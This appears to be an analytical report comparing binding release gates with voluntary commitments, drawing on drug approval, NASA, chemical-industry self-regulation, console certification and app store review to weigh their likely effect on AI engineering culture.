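# Do binding release gates change engineering culture more than voluntary AI safety commitments?

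## What a release gate is and how to compare it with a promise

A release gate is a check that a product must pass before it ships, where someone has the power to refuse. Console games and new drugs both go through one before they reach the public. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about conduct that no outside body can enforce by blocking a release or imposing a penalty. The safety commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are an example. One argument for binding rules on AI is that a gate changes how engineers work, while a promise mostly changes what a company publishes. Testing that argument requires defining a gate, defining "how engineers work" in observable terms, and separating the effect of the rule from other differences between those who are subject to it and those who aren't.

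### The five parts of a gate

A release gate has a written criterion, evidence about the product, a tester who judges the evidence, someone who can refuse the release, and a rule for exceptions. The first three come from ordinary product testing. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the usual sequence: a requirement, an examination that yields evidence, a decision on whether the product meets the requirement, a formal statement of the result, and later surveillance to keep that statement true. This sequence doesn't include the power to stop a sale, which has to come from a law, a contract or control of the shop.

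A gate can fail at any of its five parts. Carnahan and Phelps give a small example of a bad criterion, a standard for the electrical safety of a coffee pot that covers the cord but not the heating element. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable AI models, gives a far worse example. In 1937 the control laboratory of the S.E. Massengill Company cleared a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison that killed more than 100 people.

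Evidence can also be real but come from a different version of the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX-8, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. The strength of a regulator's power to refuse depends on details such as time limits. The 1938 law that followed the sulfanilamide deaths gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. Congress extended that to 180 days in 1962, after another drug disaster.

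Exceptions are easy to overlook because they are in the small print. US law requires approval for high-risk medical devices, but according to the FDA's *PMA Approvals*, makers of devices on sale before May 28, 1976 got extra time to apply. A platform owner may instead grant a waiver, which allows a product to ship even though it has failed a criterion.

### From promise to permit

The five parts put the common arrangements in a rough order.

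| Arrangement | Criterion | Who judges the evidence | Who can refuse | Who decides exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guideline | Often general | Nobody has to | Nobody | No exceptions needed |
| Self-declaration | Written requirement | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Internal gate | The company's own | Colleagues outside the project | The company's managers | The same managers |
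| Platform certification | The platform owner's | The owner or its contractor | The owner, on its own platform | The owner |
| Statutory permit | Set under law | The regulator | The regulator, across the market | The law and the regulator |

In self-declaration, a developer states that its product meets a requirement, and others accept the statement without an outside test. Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches* uses "certification" only for a finding by a third party. A company's internal gate falls between the two. In Stage-Gate, a method for managing product development, a project team brings its results to gatekeepers, who measure them against fixed criteria and decide whether to continue the project, kill it, hold it or send it back. This check can be strict, but its weakness as a safety measure is that the gatekeepers work for the company that wants to ship the product,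 and one of the standard criteria is financial reward against risk.

The strictest release gate is a statutory permit. *Certified Safe* defines this regime as one in which a firm cannot legally market a product until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* applies this rule to devices that sustain life or carry an unreasonable risk of injury. The FDA calls this approval "in effect, a private license", and a device that fails the requirements cannot be sold.

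Some arrangements resemble release gates but aren't binding. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which developers of certain frontier models (general-purpose AI models near the highest level of capability available) may give the government limited access for a short period before release. The framework includes evidence and a tester, but developers can decline to take part. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (BBB National Programs, 2026) makes a similar distinction between review, which lets a government and a company exchange information, and accountability, which also requires standards, independent evaluation and some way to judge conduct against those standards.

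Platform owners, such as console makers and app stores, are harder to classify. They are third parties in the ordinary sense because they did not build the product, but ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) requires a third party to be independent of the provider and to have no user interest in the product. The standard distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organization's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A platform owner is usually independent of the developers it checks, but it is not obviously impartial, since it wants popular products on its platform, often takes a share of their sales, and may sell competing products. It also has a reason to be strict, because customers blame the platform for what they buy there, so its criteria will tend to cover harms that hurt the platform. NIST notes that commercial testing laboratories also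 have a financial stake in the assessment itself.

### Engineering culture, and why quality is a different thing

Engineering culture is what engineers routinely do, what concerns they raise and what they refuse to ship, including when nobody is checking. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's account of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, similarly describes culture as the values, norms, beliefs and practices that define "the way we do things here".

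Put like that, culture sounds too vague to measure. Four signs make it observable.

- **What triggers a safety discussion.** It may be an engineer's doubt about a design, or only the approach of a submission date. Before the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a joint in its boosters had repeatedly behaved in unexpected ways, and managers had come to treat this as an acceptable flight risk.
- **Who can stop a release, and who carries the burden of proof.** The commission that investigated Challenger found that NASA had required a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe, when it should have required proof that it was safe.
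- **When engineers find faults.** Faults that surface during design suggest a different way of working from faults that surface in the last week before submission.
- **What engineers do about risks that no outsider checks.** This sign is the most telling, because fear of a failed test cannot explain it.

Documents are a poor substitute for these observations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the policies in which AI companies state which risks trigger which safeguards. It gave 8 of 12 companies 10% or lower on risk culture, but it gave xAI 50%, partly for saying that it might survey employees about future developments, and Anthropic 50% for mandatory training in information security. These scores are based on what companies wrote, so a company with careful engineers and a thin policy would score badly, and one with careless engineers and a thorough policy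 could score well.

Product quality is also separate from culture, because a gate can raise it by rejecting bad products even if no developer changes their habits. Zhu, Proksch and colleagues (2024), in *What is an App Store?*, cite a comparison in which several Chinese Android stores screened apps less diligently than Google Play and carried significantly more fake, cloned and malicious ones. A gate can also change how developers work without changing their attitudes to safety. In another study that Zhu and colleagues cite, developers scheduled their releases around the store's approval period.

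### Two expectations about what a gate does

Supporters of gates expect the threat of losing market access to make everyone at a company take responsibility for safety. A failed check delays revenue, so managers who would otherwise dismiss a concern have a reason to hear it early. Competition is another reason to favor gates. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes voluntary safety as a prisoner's dilemma: all companies gain if all are careful, but a company that cuts corners moves faster and spends less, which pushes the others to follow. A gate that binds every competitor removes much of that advantage, so an engineer can ask for another month of testing without asking the company to fall behind.

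Sceptics expect companies to meet the letter of a requirement without changing the underlying work. Kroll and colleagues list symbolic compliance, easily gamed standards, and risk management done for its own sake among the hazards of large organizations. An outside check may even weaken responsibility inside the company if engineers start to see safety as the tester's job.

NASA's experience after Challenger gives the sceptics limited support. The agency carried out many of the reforms that the investigators recommended, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the old practices had returned by the eve of the Columbia accident: too little concern about deviations, a silent safety program and schedule pressure. However, NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority over safety throughout the agency that the Challenger investigators had called for, and each space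 flight center kept a safety organization that reported to the center's own director. The episode therefore shows that a culture can outlast a reorganization prompted from outside, but it is much weaker evidence about what would have happened had the safety office been able to refuse a launch.

Supporters and sceptics can agree that developers will improve on whatever the gate tests, but they disagree about untested risks. The supporters' account implies that developers will also take more care with those risks, while the sceptics' account implies that they will take the same care as before, or less as effort moves toward the test.

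Promises may also have advantages. Wildeford points out that voluntary practice can show which rules are workable before a legislature enacts them, and that courts may use common industry practice to judge whether a company was negligent. Organizational sociologists add that members of a voluntary scheme can shame laggards, absorb new norms and copy good methods from one another. The chemical industry has seriously tested these mechanisms.

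### Responsible Care, a promise without sanctions

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop describe the program as an attempt to fundamentally change corporate culture. By 2000, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it. The US association required all its members to join. Six codes covered more than 100 management practices, but they set no emission levels, and firms chose their own targets. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never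 done so for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used legally required US emissions reports for 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each sector and year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit. They scored each facility on the difference between its actual and predicted emissions, which let them compare large plants with small ones.

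Firms that polluted more than their sector's norm were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. That method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them, with membership growing from 130 firms to 160. The results suggest that the program did not speed up its members' improvement, but it is uncertain whether it slowed them down.

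Emissions across the whole industry meanwhile fell by nearly 50%, so someone who compared only members, before and after, could have reported a success.

King and Lenox concluded that schemes like Responsible Care may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". They contrasted it with the nuclear industry's own oversight institute, which twice gave its assessments of plants to the government regulator; in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear scheme also had fewer members and weaker competition, so the contrast suggests but does not prove that outside sanctions made the difference. Responsible Care lacked a measurable criterion and an outside tester as well as sanctions, and the study cannot show which gap mattered most.

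By 2002, the industry was answering the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a security program with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Third-party certification became mandatory for members in 2005. In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no statistically significant effect. These results don't rule out a modest benefit, but they don't show that outside certification made the scheme effective while a firm that failed could go on selling chemicals.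 All these studies measure emissions and accidents, so any conclusion about culture has to be inferred from those outcomes.

### Three comparisons and what can mislead in each

No one assigns developers at random to gates and promises. Researchers have to use the variation that exists, and it comes in three forms.

Researchers can compare a strict platform with a lenient one. The main danger is a selection effect, where the platforms differ because they attract different developers or products. Malware authors will avoid a store that screens apps, and careful studios may prefer it, so the strict store looks better even if its rules changed no one's behavior. In Responsible Care, selection made the promise look worse, because dirtier firms had the most to gain from membership. Measures can also vary between platforms. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that reviews of the same games differed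 significantly between mobile stores and the PC store Steam, which makes user ratings unreliable for this comparison.

Comparing the same platform before and after a rule becomes binding holds the platform constant, but other things can change in the meantime, as with the industry-wide fall in emissions. Rules also tend to follow an unusually bad year, so an ordinary year would have looked better even without the rule. Developers who cannot comply may leave, which raises the average even if nobody who stayed has improved. A new check can also find faults that previously went unrecorded, making quality seem to fall. A comparison group outside the rule helps because researchers can subtract its change from the change in the group under the rule, as Li and colleagues did with chemical firms outside the program. This method fails if the rule also affects the comparison group. King and Lenox thought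 Responsible Care might have affected non-members by turning public attention toward them.

The remaining option is to compare checked and unchecked rules on one platform. Because the developers, products and dates are the same, this largely removes bias from selection among developers. Selection among rules can still bias the comparison, because a platform owner will tend to check rules that are easy to test or harmful to break, and developers might have followed those rules more closely even without checks.

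This last comparison is also the easiest to misread. If developers follow the checked rules far more often than the unchecked ones, that is good evidence that enforcement produces compliance, but it is evidence against a change in culture, because engineers who cared about safety itself would have followed both. It is more useful to measure compliance with the unchecked rules alone, before and after enforcement of the others begins. A rise would mean that habits have spread beyond the checked rules, while a fall would probably mean that developers have moved effort from the unchecked rules to the checked ones.

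## How console certification decides whether a game can ship

Console makers have run release gates since the 1980s. The American home video game market collapsed in 1983, partly because anyone able to make a cartridge for Atari's console could sell one, and shops filled up with games that few people wanted. When Nintendo brought its console to the United States in 1985, it fitted a lockout chip that kept unlicensed cartridges from running, so publishers needed a license and had to submit their games for approval. Nintendo put a seal on the box to assure buyers that it had approved the game and that the game would work with the console. The seal also included the word "quality", although plenty of poor games carried the seal, and Nintendo dropped the word from the North American version in 2003.

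In an account published by Kotaku Australia, Rami Ismail, co-founder of the game studio Vlambeer, traces today's console certification to this "Seal of Quality" mindset. He says PC stores such as Steam, by contrast, let developers release a game or patch whenever they like, often check only the store page first, and leave developers to deal with the consequences if the product is broken.

### One submission from start to finish

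Contracts can stop developers from describing certification in detail, but Microsoft publishes much of its procedure for Xbox. Its criteria are the Xbox Requirements, which cover areas such as stability, privacy, multiplayer and saved games. According to Microsoft's *Certification guide*, each requirement that its team tests has a written test case with steps, expected behavior and examples of passing and failing.

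If a new feature or a technical limit will make a game break a certification requirement, the studio can ask for an exception, but it must settle the request before submitting the game. It can also pay for a practice test beforehand. Microsoft's *Certification paid services* lists options from a basic one-day test to one in which a larger team tries to complete the game several times. A practice test produces a list of faults but no pass or fail result, and a game with no listed faults can still fail certification later.

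The final submission goes through a malware scan, a check of the software package, and then build verification tests, a short set of tests that establish whether the game is complete enough to examine. In the PC version of these tests, one common failure Microsoft lists is a game that won't start on a clean machine because the studio forgot to include a software library. Games that pass are then tested against every requirement that applies to them, and console games are tested on ordinary retail machines. If something blocks testing, such as a missing test account, Microsoft can put the submission on hold or fail it.

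Testing ends in a pass or fail report, and a game with a fail report cannot go on sale. The report gives the studio what it needs to find each fault. Microsoft's *XR Failure Mode Analysis* lists the requirement, the device and build, the exact steps that trigger the problem, and what the game should have done. After the studio fixes the blocking faults and resubmits, the testers confirm those fixes before restarting the full test. Studios can pay for faster testing, which takes two to three calendar days and has the same coverage.

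Failing certification can delay a game's release by weeks. Ubisoft's developers had hoped to release the online shooter XDefiant at the end of August 2023, but it failed console certification. In a statement reproduced in Shacknews' *XDefiant could get an October release due to console certification failure*, they said they had spent three to four weeks fixing problems and needed almost two more before resubmitting the game. A clean pass would have allowed a release in the second half of September. They thought a "conditional Pass" was also likely, which would require a patch on launch day and push the release into October.

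### How Microsoft scores a fault

Testers find many faults in any large game, and most do not justify stopping a release. Microsoft sorts them with Failure Mode Analysis, in which testers score each fault on independent scales for severity, probability and repeatability. Microsoft's *Failure Mode Analysis (FMA) reference overview* sets out the scales.

| Severity: how bad the fault is | Probability: share of players who take the steps that can trigger it | Repeatability: whether it happens again |
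| --- | --- | --- |
| −4: no relevant effect | −3: 0–10% | −3: won't happen a second time |
| 1: very minor | 2: 11–20% | 2: low |
| 2: minor | 3: 21–40% | 3: moderate |
| 6: moderate | 4: 41–70% | 4: high |
| 12: critical | 6: 71–90% | 5: almost certain |
| 22: catastrophic | 8: 91–100% | 6: certain |

The tester adds the three numbers. A total of 18 to 36 makes the fault a Condition for Resubmission, which blocks the release. A total of 14 to 17 makes it a Standard Reporting Issue, which goes into the report but does not block the release. A total of 13 or below makes it only a note.

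Testers rate a fault's severity by matching it to scenarios Microsoft has written for each test case, instead of judging each fault afresh. They rate repeatability by how often they can reproduce the fault. In Microsoft's example, testers trigger a fault in five of five attempts on one console and four of five on another. With 9 reproductions in 10 attempts, they calculate 9 ÷ 10 × 6 = 5.4 and score it as 5.

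Suppose that fault is a crash, which has a severity of 12 in Microsoft's *FMA* entry for title stability. If it happens when the player launches the game, nearly every player will encounter it, so probability is 8, the total is 12 + 8 + 5 = 25, and the game cannot ship. If the same crash happens only in one submenu of one game mode, probability falls to −3 and the total to 14, so the game can ship.

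Slowdown and visual glitches are treated more leniently. Microsoft's *FMA* entry for title quality assigns a severity of 2 to slowdown that distracts players without stopping their progress. The table below applies the scales to several faults.

| Fault | Severity | Probability | Repeatability | Total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash at launch | 12 | 8 | 5 | 25 | Blocks |
| Same crash in a rarely visited submenu | 12 | −3 | 5 | 14 | Reported |
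| Distracting slowdown that every player meets every time | 2 | 8 | 6 | 16 | Reported |
| Slowdown that makes progress difficult, equally common | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 | Blocks |
| Loss of all saved data, on a rare path and never repeated | 22 | −3 | −3 | 16 | Reported |

Under this scoring, a minor fault can never block a game, however common it is, because its highest possible total is 16. A critical fault can't block one either if no more than 10% of players take the steps that lead to it, because its total can't exceed 15. This rule is sensible for a crash that loses someone half an hour of play, but it would be terrible for faults in a pacemaker.

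Microsoft accepts that the probability score is somewhat subjective, but maintains that the final result is right even when testers' judgments differ slightly. This can't be true at every boundary. The submenu crash totals 14 and becomes a note in a report if a tester thinks 10% of players will go there, but totals 19 and blocks the release if the tester thinks 11% will. An older Microsoft text, *Failure Mode Analysis (FMA)*, calls the method "a guideline" and allows the test lead to treat a bug more seriously than its score indicates. The current overview lacks that sentence.

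Testers also score each fault separately, so a game can have two hundred minor faults and no blocking one. A few scenarios do count faults together. For example, a significant number of wrong images or lines of dialogue in critical parts of the game has a severity of 12.

### Fixes promised for launch day

Even a total above 18 does not always stop a release. Microsoft's definition of a blocking fault allows the studio to fix it in an update delivered within a set time, "often by day one" of play, which amounts to a temporary waiver. XDefiant's developers expected something similar from their conditional pass.

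Launch-day patches are common because developers keep fixing a game after they finish the version that goes onto discs, known as the gold build. By launch, that build "can already be a few months old", according to Game Informer's *Vlambeer's Rami Ismail Speaks Out About Mysterious Console Certification Process* (2016). The version that passed certification may therefore differ from the one people play, and a promise about the patched version can influence the decision to certify the disc version.

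Under current Xbox rules, Microsoft tests everything a studio submits before a game's release, including a launch-day patch. Microsoft's *Cert Bypass* describes a program that lets updates to a released game skip the full test if the game has no unfixed blocking faults and no serious unresolved warnings from Microsoft's monitoring. Microsoft audits some of these games and tracks measures such as crashes per launch. For example, if a game crashes in 4% of launches on older consoles but 15% on newer ones, Microsoft can set a target and a deadline, and can suspend the exemption if the studio doesn't meet them. The program replaces a check on the studio's work with evidence from players, who encounter the faults first.

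### What games fail on

Crashes and freezes are the most common reason games fail certification. Microsoft (2024) attributed 38% of console certification failures to title stability in an April 2024 table, and 14% to title integrity, which covers whether a game is complete and playable. Failures to respect account privileges, such as a parent's block on multiplayer games, made up 11%. Problems with joining a multiplayer session accounted for 8%, achievements for 7% and game invitations for 6%.

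These figures are shares of all failures, so they don't show how often games fail. Stability could account for 38 of every 100 failures whether one game in twenty fails on stability or one in two. Its share could also fall without any game becoming more stable, if more games began to fail on something else.

The table gives a fair picture of what the gate is for. Problems with stability and integrity, including stability after a player suspends the game, make up 54% of console failures. Another 44% concern how the game works with the Xbox platform: accounts, multiplayer, saved games that follow a player between machines, achievements and official names. One common naming failure is showing a picture of a competitor's controller. Some of these rules protect players and some mainly protect Microsoft, and not all of them are permanent. In 2024 a game with joinable multiplayer sessions had to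 let players send invitations from inside the game, but by August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described this feature as recommended rather than required.

### Cyberpunk 2077

The best-known case of a certified game that many buyers found unacceptable is Cyberpunk 2077, a role-playing game from the Polish company CD Projekt. In October 2020, the company delayed its release from November 19 to December 10. Joint chief executive Adam Kiciński explained the delay on a call with investors (transcript in CD Projekt, 2020). The game was already "certified on the current gens by both Sony and Microsoft", meaning the PlayStation 4 and Xbox One, but it needed more optimization for those machines. Kiciński said the company could have released it in November anyway. He also regretted that the team had not built playable versions earlier, because too many parts of the game had come together late.

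CD Projekt thus held back a game that had already passed both gates. The extra three weeks were not enough, and the game crashed and ran poorly for players on the older consoles. In a second call with investors on December 14, Kiciński said that management had been too focused on releasing the game and had "ignored the signals about the need for additional time" (CD Projekt, 2020). Reviewers had received the console version only one day before release.

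An investor then asked whether Microsoft and Sony had known about the bugs and let the game pass partly because CD Projekt had promised to fix them. Michał Nowakowski, the board member responsible for publishing, answered that the failure was "definitely on our side". He said he could "only assume that they trusted that we're going to fix things" by release.

People have inferred a lot from that remark, but Nowakowski was guessing at other companies' reasons in reply to a leading question, and he did not mention a waiver. A GamesBeat columnist went further and wrote that CD Projekt had revealed that the game bypassed final certification, adding that developers know they can get waivers if they plan to fix the issues by launch. The bypass claim is hard to reconcile with Kiciński's October statement, unless the certificates depended on promised fixes. The XDefiant case makes a conditional pass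 plausible, but it does not show that Cyberpunk 2077 received one. It is also possible that the faults testers found in October were not serious enough to block certification, so the game needed no waiver.

About a week after the release, Sony decided to remove the game from the PlayStation Store until further notice, after discussing full refunds with CD Projekt. CD Projekt told investors about the decision in *Current report no. 66/2020* (2020). Shops kept selling discs, and people who had bought the game online kept their copies. The game returned to the store in June 2021, six months later. VGC's *Cyberpunk is finally back on PlayStation, but Sony warns* reported that the store page still carried a warning that players had performance problems and that Sony did not recommend buying the game for the PS4.

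Sony therefore used its power over the shop twice. It had test results and perhaps a promise when it certified the game, and it stopped online sales after release, when players complained and asked for refunds.

Before Sony's announcement, developers at a CD Projekt staff meeting asked the directors blunt questions about unrealistic deadlines and relentless overtime, according to Fortune's *Sony pulls Cyberpunk 2077 video game from PlayStation Store* (2020). Their questions and the signals that Kiciński admitted ignoring suggest that some people inside the company knew the game needed more time. They could not use certification to make that case because the game had already passed.

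### Platform compliance or quality?

Ismail argued that people had misunderstood certification. According to Game World Observer, he said Sony and Microsoft were not responsible for the state of the game, because a certified game may still have glitches and performance problems, or may not even work properly. A writer at PlayStation LifeStyle agreed and blamed the leaders who had released the game despite its known faults. CD Projekt's management accepted much the same blame.

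This defense is right about performance but overstated as a description of Xbox certification today. Microsoft requires games to meet its quality standards, and a game that leaves the average player permanently unable to progress has a severity of 22. The criterion is more about whether players can get through a game than whether it is good, so a game can be miserable to play and still meet it. If the current Xbox rules had applied to Cyberpunk 2077, a repeatable crash likely to affect more than a tenth of players could have blocked it, but distracting slowdown could not have.

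That is only a thought experiment, because Sony's criteria may differ and Microsoft's have changed. Microsoft's *XR change history* records that on January 1, 2021, three weeks after Cyberpunk 2077 came out, the company added specifics to its title quality requirement. The entry gives no reason and does not mention the game.

The GamesBeat columnist recalled that the game launched with a scene that caused epileptic seizures. Both console makers had certified the game, although a safety gate ought to catch this kind of harm. Microsoft offers a check for photosensitivity, but it is part of an optional accessibility test that studios pay for.

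### Do consoles get fewer defects than PC stores?

Microsoft's *Top failing XBOX certification tests* reports that crashes and freezes make up 34% of PC failures, close to the 38% for title stability on consoles. Both figures come from games that went through certification, because Microsoft also certifies PC games that use Xbox services, so they are not evidence about games on stores that check less.

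A direct test would compare crashes per launch for the same games, over the same weeks, on a certified console and on a store such as Steam. Neither Microsoft's figures nor the arguments over Cyberpunk 2077 include this comparison, so they don't show whether console certification reduces the defects that players encounter. Cyberpunk 2077 alone would be misleading evidence. CD Projekt reported far better feedback from PC players than from console players, but the consoles were old machines struggling with a game that Kiciński had described as made for newer ones.

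Even a careful study could miss a real benefit, because console certification may also improve the PC games in the comparison group. Studios often build the console and PC versions from much of the same code, so a crash they fix to satisfy Microsoft or Sony may disappear from the PC version too.

In April 2025, Microsoft extended its console requirements on stability and quality to PC games that use Xbox services. Researchers could also test certification's effect by comparing crash rates for those games before and after the change, with PC games outside the program as a comparison group. Under its general store policy, Microsoft was already failing PC games that crashed, so the change was smaller than it looks and a null result would be weak evidence against certification. Microsoft would be well placed to run the comparison because it already collects data on crashes per launch for Xbox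 games.

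## Whether app stores with stricter review get better apps

App stores allow a better comparison than consoles, because the two largest had opposite review policies for years while carrying many of the same apps. Apple reviews every app and update before publication. Google, whose Android store also dates from 2008, long let developers publish immediately and removed bad apps afterwards. If strict review improves apps, the apps in Apple's store should have been better during the years when only Apple had it.

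### How each store checks an app

Apple's reviewers use automated tools and check each submission against published guidelines. *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store* (Lin, 2021) summarizes the five groups of rules: safety, performance, business, design and legal. The performance rules cover bugs and crashes and require the description and screenshots to match the app. Developers can correct a rejected app and resubmit it.

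Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 9,100,620 submissions and 2,093,244 rejections, or 23%. Reviewers cited performance rules in 1.35 million rejections and safety rules in about 151,000, though one rejection can cite several rules. Most of what Apple rejects seems to be unfinished or misdescribed software. The safety figure understates the number of dangerous submissions because it leaves out privacy violations, which fall under the legal rules and led to more than 443,000 rejections. Apple also approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection. Since the same app can go through review many times, none of these figures shows how many apps Apple never approved.

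Google initially reviewed apps less strictly than Apple. In 2013 developers could publish on Google Play with a "simple click of the mouse" (Comino, Manenti and Mariuzzo, 2018, *Updates Management in Mobile Applications*). In February of that year Google removed 60,000 spammy and low-quality apps at once. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, date the larger change to 2017 and 2018, when Google improved its automated review and began removing outdated apps and apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. Google (2026) now describes a system much closer to Apple's, with more than 10,000 safety checks on every app, human reviewers who use generative AI to find malicious patterns, and identity verification and testing requirements for developers.

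Approval covers only the version that the reviewers saw. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a calculator or a puzzle, and were then changed to defraud people, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

### Why a rejection count does not measure quality

Google blocked 2.28 million apps in 2023, 2.36 million in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports that Google attributes the fall to its defenses, which it says now deter people from trying to publish bad apps. Apple presents its two million rejections as a sign of vigilance. Because companies present both high and falling counts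 as success, the counts are weak evidence of how well review works.

The number of rejections depends on how many bad apps arrive and what share of them the reviewers catch. If a store receives 100 bad apps one year and catches 90, then receives 60 the next year and catches 40, rejections fall by more than half. That looks like deterrence, but the number of bad apps reaching users has risen from 10 to 20. Checks before submission also reduce rejections. Google now warns developers about some common faults while they are still writing the code, so they can fix faults that would otherwise have led to rejection.

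Neither company publishes the number of bad apps that get through review, which would be the useful measure. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) notes that deceptive apps still occasionally pass Apple's review. Lin studied removals by comparing daily snapshots of Apple's store from January 2019 to April 2020. More than a million apps disappeared in those 16 months. About 85% had no user ratings, so few people can have been using them, but 5% had at some point ranked among the top 1,500 in their category. One was a gambling app disguised as a weather forecast, which had 119,759 ratings by the time it disappeared. Lin could not distinguish apps removed by Apple from those removed by developers, so the total does not measure Apple's mistakes.

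### Updates on Apple's store and on Google Play

Comino and colleagues came closest to testing whether review itself makes a difference. They used monthly data on the 1,000 most downloaded apps in each store in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom from September 2013 to February 2014, when Google still had no review like Apple's.

They argue that an update attracts attention even if it improves nothing, so a developer whose app is failing has little to lose by releasing one. They call this tactic "bet for resurrection". If Apple's reviewers block worthless updates and Google lets them through, the average update on Apple's store should be better and bring in more new users.

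Apps on Apple's store were updated every 58 days on average, and apps on Google Play every 13 days. (Fierce Network, reporting on an early draft of the paper, gave 59 and 28 days.) These averages exaggerate the difference because some Google Play apps were updated extremely often. In a typical month, 54% of the Google Play apps and 45% of the Apple apps were updated.

Developers tend to update an app when it is doing badly, so simply comparing updated apps with the rest would make updates look less useful than they are. Comino and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, which help predict whether an app will be updated but should not affect its downloads in any other way. One was the age of the current version. This choice is open to question, since an app may lose new users because its current version is old.

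The table gives their estimates of how much an update adds to download growth. They measured growth as the change in the logarithm of monthly downloads, so an estimate of 0.30 means about a third more downloads that month than without the update.

| Updates compared | iTunes | Google Play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All apps in the main sample | 0.30 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Apps available in both stores | 0.29 | 0.27 |
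| Same apps, updated in both stores that month | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Same apps, updated in one store only | 0.88 | 0.04 (not significant) |

On iTunes, a little of the gain reverses the following month, which leaves the paper's main result of a 26% increase in download growth.

The first two rows compare all apps with those available in both stores. Across all apps, an update had a much larger effect on iTunes than on Google Play. Among the shared apps, which have the same developers and products, the gap nearly disappears. On these estimates, most of the gap came from selection, meaning the apps and developers that each store attracted. A second method, which matched updated apps with similar apps that had no update, left a larger gap among the shared apps: 0.22 to 0.36 on iTunes against 0.10 to 0.17 on Google Play. How much of the gap is due to selection therefore depends on the method.

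To isolate the effect of review, Comino and colleagues looked at when developers updated the apps available in both stores. They assumed that if a developer updated an app in both stores in the same month, the two updates were alike, so the Google Play version had in effect passed Apple's check. These updates raised downloads on Google Play, while updates released only on Google Play had no detectable effect. Comino and colleagues conclude that Apple's check kept out weak updates.

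Another plausible explanation is that developers are likely to coordinate their biggest releases across stores and advertise them, whereas an update for Google Play alone may fix a problem on certain Android phones, which gives new users no reason to install the app. In the paper's simpler regressions, updates released in both stores also did better on iTunes than iTunes-only updates (0.31 versus 0.17), even though Apple had checked both groups. The estimate of 0.88 in the table points the other way, but it is very imprecise, and Comino and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for it. The paper gives good evidence of selection but only suggestive evidence that review improved the updates.

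Downloads are also a rough proxy for quality. Priori, the analytics company that supplied the data, estimated them from rankings, ratings and reviews, and its estimates for 2,000 Android apps were off by about 25% on average. It counted only first-time installations, so an update that stopped an app from crashing for a million existing users would not raise the figures unless it also attracted new users. A good advertising campaign could raise them without any improvement to the app. Because the main estimates cover only apps that stayed in the top 1,000 for at least four months, they leave out the obscure apps where review might matter most.

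### Harmful apps in official and alternative stores

Malware is easier to count than app quality. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone*, used June to September 2019 records from 12 million Android devices whose owners had installed a security company's software. The records showed which program had installed each app, so the researchers could trace it to Google Play, another store, a web browser or the phone's manufacturer. They counted an app as unwanted if enough antivirus engines flagged it. This definition covered aggressive advertising software as well as malware.

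About 0.6% of the apps installed through Google Play were unwanted, compared with 3.2% through alternative stores and 3.8% through web downloads. Google Play still delivered 67% of all unwanted installations because it delivered 87% of all installations. Alternative stores accounted for 5.7% of installations and 10.4% of unwanted ones, so an installation from them was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. The difference between the first two percentages is larger, about five times, presumably because they count each app once, however many people installed it.

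This is fairly strong evidence that Google Play was safer, but only weak evidence about why, since alternative stores may attract different users and developers. Safety also varied widely among the alternative stores. Amazon's and Vivo's were almost as safe as Google Play, while users of some other large stores were up to 19 times as likely to encounter an unwanted app. The sample included few devices in China, where alternative stores matter most.

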